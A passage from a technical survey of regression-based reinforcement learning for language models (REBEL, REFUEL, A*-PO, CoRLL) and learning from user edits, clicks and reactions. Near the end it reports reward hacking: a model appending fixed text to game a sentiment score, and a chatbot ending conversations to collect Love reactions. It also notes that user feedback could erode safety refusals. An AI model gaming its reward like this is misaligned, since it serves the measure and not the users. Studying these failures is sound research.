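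The paper's introduction gives the Llama 3 model a length-controlled win rate of 30.1% and an MT-Bench score of 8.16, but neither number matches any round in the results. They may be left over from an earlier run. Pythia and Llama 3 have long been superseded, so all of these scores now matter only for comparing methods.

REBEL also trained an image generator to produce images that a model would predict to have high aesthetic ratings. The predicted ratings rose faster than with a PPO-style method at first and ended at about the same level.

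### REFUEL and long conversations

REBEL treats a prompt and its response as the whole interaction. Applying such a method to dialogue usually means treating everything before the last reply as one long prompt. An older model or a person wrote the earlier replies in the training data, but in use the model has to continue from its own earlier replies, including its mistakes, and it may never have trained on conversations like that. Statisticians call this kind of mismatch between training and test inputs covariate shift.

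Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, designed REFUEL, a successor to REBEL, to address this. All seven authors had also written the REBEL paper, but Joachims was not among them. The method works as follows:

1. The current policy talks to a user, real or simulated, up to a randomly chosen turn $h$. Call the conversation so far $s_h$.
2. From that same point the policy writes two different replies, $y_h$ and $y'_h$.
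3. Both conversations continue to the end separately, with the policy writing all the later replies.
4. A reward model scores each complete conversation, giving $R$ and $R'$.

REBEL's regression then updates the policy, with $s_h$ as the prompt, $y_h$ and $y'_h$ as the two responses, and $R - R'$ as the target.

A single difference $R - R'$ is noisy because it depends on randomness in the later turns. But the two conversations are identical up to turn $h$, so on average the difference measures how much better one reply is than the other for the rest of the conversation. Least squares estimates this average, so REFUEL can tolerate the noise and doesn't need a critic to predict future reward. For example, a clarifying question might receive no immediate reward but still get a positive target because the conversation goes better afterwards.

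In the main test, Llama-3.1-70B simulated the user in five-turn conversations. GPT-4 compared the trained 8-billion-parameter models' replies with the untrained model's across 500 conversations.

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL, last turn, old conversations | 51.6 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 48.4 | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| REBEL, last turn, own conversations | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
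| REFUEL | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

The older method made the model worse than it was without that training. Training with REBEL on the model's own conversations and fresh replies recovered 7.5 points, and training on every turn, as REFUEL does, added another 2.4. So covariate shift seems to be a real problem, and much of it can be fixed without REFUEL.

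On average, Llama-3.1-70B was well ahead of the 8-billion-parameter model that Gao and colleagues trained with REFUEL. They emphasize the smaller model's advantage in long dialogues, where it led only at turns four and five, by 4.2 and 3.2 points. With 500 conversations, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points. The smaller model was also trained with the same simulated user that was used in the test, while the larger model was not. In a second test, REFUEL beat the best REBEL variant by 2.6 points on one dataset and 6.2 on another, but people had written the questions in advance, so the questions could not respond to what the model said.

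### From preferences to checkable answers

From 2025 on, much of the work on reinforcement learning for language models turned to mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. The reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so training doesn't need a reward model to predict what people prefer.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, became the standard algorithm here. GRPO generates a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With that division, if two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but has no critic.

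REBEL works with such rewards unchanged. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, compared it with GRPO, PPO and a new method of their own, $A^*$-PO. Five of the seven authors had also written the REBEL paper, so they are unlikely to have run it carelessly. These are their results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on competition mathematics:

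| Method | Hours | Peak memory | KL from start | MATH500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20.5 | 93% | 0.133 | 74.4 | 55.5 |
| GRPO | 20.2 | 78% | 0.172 | 73.2 | 55.9 |
| REBEL | 14.7 | 99% | 0.124 | 74.6 | 56.9 |
| $A^*$-PO | 11.0 | 77% | 0.078 | 76.2 | 56.3 |

REBEL was at least as accurate as GRPO here and took about a quarter less time. With smaller models, neither method was consistently more accurate. The accuracy differences are small for a test of 500 problems, and GRPO used only two responses per prompt, which is a very small group.

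As the memory column shows, REBEL used more memory than PPO at all three model sizes because it processes two responses at once in each update. When Brantley and colleagues moved to contexts of 16,384 tokens, REBEL ran out of memory. Its low memory use in the 2024 efficiency test evidently depended on the short summaries and the setup used there.

$A^*$-PO avoids pairs by estimating the partition function that REBEL cancels. Before training, it samples eight answers per prompt from the reference policy and computes

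$$\hat V(x) = \beta\log\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}$$

which approximates $\beta\log Z(x)$. With two correct answers out of eight and $\beta = 1/2$, the value they used, $\hat V$ is 0.477. During training, a single response per prompt is enough, and the policy fits $\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ to $r(x,y) - \hat V(x)$. In this example that is 0.523 for a correct answer and −0.477 for a wrong one.

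But for the training stage, they reduced $\beta$ to 0.001. The log-probability of that correct answer would then have to rise by 523, far more than training could achieve. As with REBEL's huge step size, the squared loss behaves more like REINFORCE with a good baseline and a weak KL penalty than like a regression expected to fit its targets.

### Regression at larger scale

The most prominent use of a regression loss comes from outside the REBEL group. According to Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, the Chinese models Kimi K1.5 and K2 were trained by fitting

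$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} \approx \frac{r(x,y) - \bar r(x)}{\tau}$$

with a squared loss, where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward for the prompt and $\tau$ plays the part of $1/\eta$. This is REBEL's family of methods, though that doesn't mean the Kimi developers got the idea from REBEL. The difference lies in the partition function. REBEL removes it exactly by subtraction, while the Kimi formula replaces $\tau\log Z$ with the average reward, which is accurate only when $\tau$ is large.

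Xu and colleagues show that the approximation error is useful. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are correct and $\tau = 0.1$. The exact update would cut the share of wrong answers from 90% to 0.04% in one round, while the Kimi update, with a perfect fit, would cut that share to about 25%. In effect, the approximation adds a second penalty on large changes in probability. This penalty is strongest when few answers are correct, which is also when estimates of the partition function are least reliable. At a 10% success rate, for example, eight samples contain no correct answer 43% of the time. In their experiments on mathematics, the Kimi method outperformed GRPO and was more stable and faster.

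Another argument for regression is that it can use stale data. Large training systems generate text with separate, faster software, often from a slightly older copy of the policy, so data meant to be on-policy are slightly off-policy. GRPO users correct for this by reweighting tokens, which adds noise. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) instead use the older copy as the reference policy in an $A^*$-PO-style regression. If $\hat V$ is accurate, the ideal policy has zero error on every response, whichever policy generated it, so old samples can still train the model toward that ideal policy.

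The OAPL method beat GRPO with reweighting on three sets of competition problems. On a coding benchmark, it matched DeepCoder, a public model trained with a modified GRPO, using about a third as many generated responses. It did so even though the copy of the model generating the responses was up to 400 updates behind the copy being trained. Several people who worked on REBEL also worked on OAPL, but Joachims did not.

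*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) adapts REBEL's regression for cases where preferences may differ from those in the model's training data.

Together, the comparisons suggest that a squared loss can replace GRPO's clipping without reducing accuracy, and that it often saves time. They don't favor REBEL's paired version in particular, since the newer methods use regression without pairs.

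### Choosing prompts of middling difficulty

Joachims coauthored a paper on which prompts to use when training with checkable answers. In GRPO, the model learns nothing from a prompt if its responses are all correct or all wrong, because every advantage is then zero. With eight responses, this happens 43% of the time when the model's success rate on the prompt is 90%, and less than 1% when it is 50%. The variance of the reward, $p(1-p)$ for a success rate of $p$, is also greatest at 50%.

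Such prompts can be found by generating several answers to each candidate and discarding the prompts that are too easy or too hard, but generating the answers takes most of the computation. Prompt Curriculum Learning (PCL) instead trains a value model alongside the policy to predict the policy's success rate from the prompt alone, and picks prompts with a predicted rate near 50%. As the policy improves, the selection shifts to harder problems. Gao and colleagues report that PCL selected suitable prompts 12.1 times faster than filtering by generated answers on one mathematics dataset and 16.9 times faster on another. For whole training runs, they claim either the best accuracy or similar accuracy in much less time.

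PCL did less well in a later comparison. In *Actor-Curator*, Gu, Light and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to choose the problems that most improve the policy, and tested this method against PCL on eight benchmarks with a 3-billion-parameter model. Their method beat PCL on all eight. Choosing problems at random also beat PCL on five, including MATH500 (83.0% against 79.8%), though PCL did much better than random choice on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown (57.2% against 44.7%).

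Gu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they compared the best score within 100 training steps, which doesn't account for PCL's quick selection. Some margins are also small. Their method solved nine of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, and PCL solved seven. Still, a curriculum ought to beat random choice.

McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Manifold Bandits*, offer a possible explanation. They tested a selection rule that, like PCL, considers only difficulty. It sped up learning on the training problems, but no way of choosing prompts was best on all benchmarks. The rule selected common types of problem too often, so the model got less practice on rare ones.

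## Learning from users' edits and logged responses

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but it can't judge whether a reply to a customer's complaint is good. The person who asked for the reply usually can, and often shows this by correcting the draft. Joachims had a theory of learning from such corrections more than a decade before CoRLL applied it to language models.

### Coactive learning

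Shivaswamy and Joachims proposed coactive learning in 2012 and extended it in a longer paper in 2015. In each round, the system receives a request and offers its best result, and the user responds with a better one. Suppose a search engine lists documents A, B, C and D, and the user clicks on B and D. The engine can infer that the user would have preferred the order B, D, A, C. Coactive learning assumes only that the user's version is better than the system's, not that it is the best possible.

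Supervised learning would treat the user's edited version as the right answer. With dueling feedback, users can choose only between the system's own options, so they can't choose a style they want until the model happens to produce it through random sampling. A user who edits the draft can introduce that style directly, which guides the model's exploration.

To test whether clicks imply better rankings, Shivaswamy and Joachims used records of 16 students answering questions with Google. They moved the clicked results to the top of the original list, and independent assessors judged how relevant the results were. The new ranking was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. Most of the ties came from queries where the clicks left the order unchanged. The inferences also held for students who had unknowingly received Google's top ten results in reverse order.

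### How much an edit improves the draft

The theory measures an edit by the share of the possible improvement that it achieves. Let $r(x,y)$ be the user's own reward, which the system never sees. For a prompt $x_t$, let $y_t$ be the draft, $\bar y_t$ the edited version and $y_t^*$ the best possible response. Feedback is $\alpha$-informative if

$$r(x_t,\bar y_t) - r(x_t,y_t) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big[r(x_t,y_t^*) - r(x_t,y_t)\big] - \xi_t$$

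for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If a draft is worth 4, the best possible response is worth 10 and the edited version is worth 5.2, the user has made 1.2 points of a possible 6, so $\alpha = 0.2$ with no slack. The slack $\xi_t$ allows for bad edits. If the user had instead lowered the value to 3.5, the edit would have fallen 1.7 points short of the required gain, and $\xi_t$ would be 1.7.

### The regret bound

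Tucker and colleagues prove a bound for any system that learns a scoring function $h_t$ from pairs and always shows the response with the highest score. When $h_t$ ranks a pair in the wrong order, it incurs a loss equal to the difference in true reward. Let $\bar\Delta_T$ be its total loss over $T$ rounds. Then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r(x_t,y_t^*) - r(x_t,y_t)\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t + \frac{\bar\Delta_T}{\alpha T}$$

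The proof starts by rearranging the definition of $\alpha$-informative feedback, which shows that the regret in each round is at most the sum of the gain from the edit and the slack, divided by $\alpha$. In the example, a gain of 1.2 divided by 0.2 gives the full regret of 6. The system showed $y_t$ because $h_t$ scored it highest, so $h_t$ can't have scored the edited version higher. If the edit is a real improvement, $h_t$ has therefore ranked the two versions wrongly, and the loss from that error equals the gain from the edit. Averaging over the rounds gives the bound.

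For linear models, the total loss has a limit of its own. Shivaswamy and Joachims add the features of the edited version to the model's weights and subtract those of the draft. They prove that average regret is then at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t + \frac{2R\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

where $R$ limits the length of the feature vectors and $w_*$ holds the true weights. With $R\lVert w_*\rVert = 1$, $\alpha = 0.2$ and no slack, 10,000 edits bring the average regret down to at most 0.1. If $\alpha$ were only 0.05, the same guarantee would take 160,000. The number of possible responses doesn't appear in the bound, which is attractive for language, where that number is astronomical.

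Neural networks have no such limit on $\bar\Delta_T$, and Tucker and colleagues say one can't expect a similar formula for them. Their theorem implies that if competent users can no longer improve the drafts, the drafts must be close to ideal. Whether training on edits ever brings a language model to that point has to be tested by experiment.

### CoRLL

CoRLL turns this scheme into a training procedure for a language model:

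1. For a prompt $x$, sample $k$ responses from the current policy $\pi_t$.
2. Compute each response's implicit reward, $\beta\log\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$, where $\pi_0$ is the fixed reference policy, and show the user the response with the highest.
3. Receive the edited version and store it as preferred to the draft.
4. After collecting a batch of such pairs, typically 64, take one gradient step on the DPO loss.

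The second step approximates finding the best of all possible responses, because there are far too many to search. As in DPO, the partition function drops out. Picking the response the policy ranks highest matters because the model learns most from an edit that contradicts its current ranking. If the policy already ranks the edited version above the draft, the model learns little from the pair.

The bound applies to any method that learns to rank pairs, not only DPO. When Tucker and colleagues replaced DPO with IPO, the model still learned, but it ended with a slightly lower reward.

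### Tests with simulated users

Collecting tens of thousands of edits from people would have cost too much, so Tucker and colleagues simulated the users. For each task, they trained an "expert" model with DPO on existing human comparisons and used its implicit reward as the true reward. In the main set-up, the expert generated five responses, and the simulated user returned the worst one that was still better than the draft. In another set-up, the expert rewrote only the last few tokens of the draft.

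They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to summarize Reddit posts and a 13-billion-parameter one to act as a helpful assistant. For comparison, they trained the same models, again using DPO, with dueling feedback, in which the expert's reward determined the preference between two of the model's own responses. GPT-4 then compared each trained model with the untrained one and also judged which of the two wrote more like the expert.

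| | CoRLL | CoRLL, noisy feedback | Dueling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, win rate | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Summaries, similarity to expert | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Assistant, win rate | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Assistant, similarity to expert | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

CoRLL also achieved higher reward at a given KL divergence from the reference policy. Rewriting just the last five tokens of each summary was enough for the model to improve. The win rates for summaries come from only 100 posts, though, so each could be off by almost 5 points. The 11-point gap on summaries is fairly convincing, but the 4-point gap on the assistant task is much less so.

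The noisy runs kept the pairs in which the expert had failed to beat the draft. This happened more often as the model improved, until over 35% of the preferences on summaries and over 45% on the assistant task favored the worse response. Learning still continued, but this noise is milder than the kind a user creates by deleting a correct paragraph in a hurry. When none of the expert's five responses beat the draft, the simulated user returned the best of them, which was probably often only a little worse.

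Smaller experiments, in which GPT-2 wrote positive film reviews, tested the parts of the method separately. Sampling three responses worked better than sampling one, but sampling nine added little more. The two large models used a single sample to save computation. More informative edits made learning faster. With the least informative edits tested (a target $\alpha$ of 0.1), CoRLL did about as well as dueling feedback. An expert trained only to score well on a sentiment classifier learned to append the same text to every review, so Tucker and colleagues had to add a reward for fluency.

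### What the expert gave away

The experiment used the expert's implicit reward both to generate the feedback and to measure success. GPT-4's judgements, which are a partly independent check, gave a result in the same direction.

The comparison with dueling feedback is harder to defend. In the dueling runs, the model in training wrote both responses, and the only feedback was which one scored higher under the expert's reward. In the CoRLL runs, the feedback included text written by a better model. Some of CoRLL's advantage must come from copying that text, and the similarity scores fit that explanation. Tucker and colleagues reply that developers rarely have to choose between the two kinds of feedback, because edits are already available wherever people correct drafts, while dueling comparisons need someone to label them. That is a good argument for using edits, but it leaves open whether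 real people's edits are as useful for training as an expert model's.

They also didn't compare CoRLL with simply fine-tuning on the edited text. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, again with a language model as the user. The simulated user had hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a question-and-answer format, and edited an 8-billion-parameter model's summaries and emails to suit them. "Strong" users fixed everything they disliked, and "weak" users fixed only some of it. The score is how much a strong user still had to edit after training, relative to the length of the response, so lower is better.

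| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on edits | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

On summaries edited by strong users, DPO made the model worse than no training. Its policies tended to repeat themselves until they reached the token limit, and Misra and colleagues suggest REBEL as one of several remedies. Fine-tuning did badly on summaries edited by weak users. The theory of Misra and colleagues predicts this, because imitating half-corrected text leaves an error that more data cannot remove. Their guarantee for DPO avoids that error but requires the data to cover the policies under consideration. Training on the sum of the DPO and fine-tuning losses worked far better on summaries,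 perhaps because the fine-tuning term stops the probability of the edited text from falling, as it can under DPO alone.

Misra and colleagues trained on a fixed log of edits, whereas CoRLL keeps collecting new edits to the current model's drafts, so their result doesn't refute CoRLL. It does give companies reason to be cautious about running DPO once over a year's worth of old edits.

### Choosing prompts from logged clicks

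Many systems log only what they showed and whether the user clicked, which is less informative than an edit. Kiyohara and colleagues use such logs to choose prompts. They presented the work at the RecSys conference under a new title, *An Off-Policy Learning Approach for Steering Sentence Generation towards Personalization* (2025).

Kiyohara's conference slides use the film *WALL-E* as an example. For a fan of science fiction, the system might add the prompt "sci-fi" and get a sentence about a robot and a cosmic revolution. For another user, the prompt "romance" might produce a sentence about a lonely robot who finds connection. Each log entry contains the user and film (together $x$), the prompt $a$, the sentence $s$ and the reward $r$, such as a click. Nobody knows whether the science-fiction fan would also have clicked on the romantic version.

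One way to fill the gap is to train a model to predict the missing rewards, but the model's errors bias the result. The other standard method, importance weighting, multiplies each logged reward by $\pi_\theta(a\mid x)/\pi_0(a\mid x)$, the probability of the prompt under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. This is correct on average as long as the old policy had some chance of choosing every prompt that the new one uses. But if the old policy chose "space" once in 1,000 times and the new one would choose it half the time, each click on a "space" sentence counts 500 times, and a few lucky clicks can decide what the policy learns. Weighting exact sentences instead of prompts doesn't help, because there are so many possible sentences that the log will rarely contain the same one twice.

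Direct Sentence Off-policy gradient (DSO), their method, pools similar sentences. Write $\phi(s)$ for the neighbourhood of a sentence $s$, in which other sentences count for less the further their embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) are from that of $s$. DSO estimates the gradient of the expected reward as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_\theta(\phi(s_i)\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(\phi(s_i)\mid x_i)}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\phi(s_i)\mid x_i)\;r_i$$

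where $\pi(\phi(s)\mid x)$ is the chance that a policy's prompt leads to a sentence in that neighbourhood. If "space", "sci-fi" and "galaxy" all produce similar sentences, a click on one is evidence for all three. Say the old policy produced such sentences 10% of the time and the new one would do so 60% of the time. The weight is then 6 instead of 500.

In practice, DSO samples prompts from the new policy, generates a sentence from each, and credits each prompt according to how closely its sentence resembles the logged one. If the neighbourhood is too wide, DSO adds bias by treating sentences as the same even when users would react to them differently. Narrowing it reduces this bias, but the weights become huge again if it is too narrow.

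In a synthetic test with 1,000 candidate prompts, DSO learned a better policy from 500 log entries than the other methods did from 8,000. Kiyohara and colleagues then used Mistral-7B to describe films from the MovieLens dataset, with 1,000 candidate prompts and 50,000 log entries. They report that DSO's improvement over descriptions written without a prompt was five times the other methods' average improvement. This ratio makes DSO's advantage seem larger than it is, because some of the other methods barely improved on the unprompted descriptions.

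A model trained to predict a user's film ratings from a description of the film supplied the rewards for these descriptions, which no user read. A sentence could therefore score well by making a film sound like something the user would enjoy, whether or not they would.

### Feedback from real users

Real feedback is plentiful but messier than the simulations. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict which chatbot messages would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that about one message in 1,000 gets. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the real reaction rate. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a mixture of this reward and the usual ones for helpfulness and safety, and tested it on live users, with at least a million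 prompts for each version.

A small weight on the new reward raised Love reactions by 9.7%, and a larger one raised them by 28% but cut the helpfulness score by 16%. Because people tend to leave Love reactions at the end of a conversation, the reward led the chatbot to start ending conversations. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some chats the chatbot said goodbye at every turn. Han and colleagues show that implicit feedback can change what real users do, which no simulation can demonstrate, but Love reactions were a poor measure of whether an answer was useful.

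Written reactions have a similar problem. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of chats and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback on the previous answer, most of it negative. They had a stronger model use users' complaints to rewrite the answers, then trained smaller models on the rewrites. This usually helped on MT-Bench's short questions. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and harder, the models did better when trained on the stronger model's fresh answers to randomly chosen prompts, without feedback. One 7-billion-parameter model scored 31.8 on WildBench with feedback and 56.2 without.

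Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. They tracked the mouse movements and gaze of 59 crowd workers reading chatbot answers. People tend to spend longer on answers they like. A classifier that used these signals predicted which of two answers a worker preferred 64% of the time, against 55% for a model that saw only the text. They chose the classifier's 50 features using all the data, including the test examples, which probably inflated its accuracy. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%. They also trained eight small models with DPO on predicted preferences. The average gain on a ten-point scale was 0.12 with the text-based predictions, 0.35 with mouse data, and 0.19 when gaze data was added.

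One message can also contain several kinds of feedback. A user might correct a fact, ask for a kitchen analogy and request an unrelated poem. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split such messages into parts. The correction changes the model's default behaviour, a second component learns when analogies are welcome, and the poem request has no effect on training. Edits can be mixed too. CoRLL treats a corrected date and a personal sign-off as one improvement, even though only the corrected date would suit other users.

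### Privacy and misuse

In the CoRLL paper's impact statement, Tucker and colleagues point out that if edits are valuable for training, large companies with many users would probably gain an advantage. Edits can also contain private information, and language models can memorize and leak their training data. They leave open whether this also happens with DPO. They want users to understand that a company may use their edits for personalization. Chang and colleagues worry that their own results could encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent.

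Tucker and colleagues also warn that someone could use personalization to remove a model's safety features, and they urge companies to guard against it. The studies of real feedback suggest this could also happen unintentionally. Meta's reward model sometimes penalized justified refusals, because users seldom reward a chatbot for refusing, and filtering the training data barely helped. In one of the chat collections, Liu and colleagues found users praising the model for harmful answers to encourage more of them, and a system that learned from that praise would become less safe.

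Kiyohara and colleagues say one reason to learn prompts instead of changing the model is that learning prompts can't remove the model's safeguards. But some prompts can still make an unchanged model produce harmful text, so someone has to vet the list of prompts.
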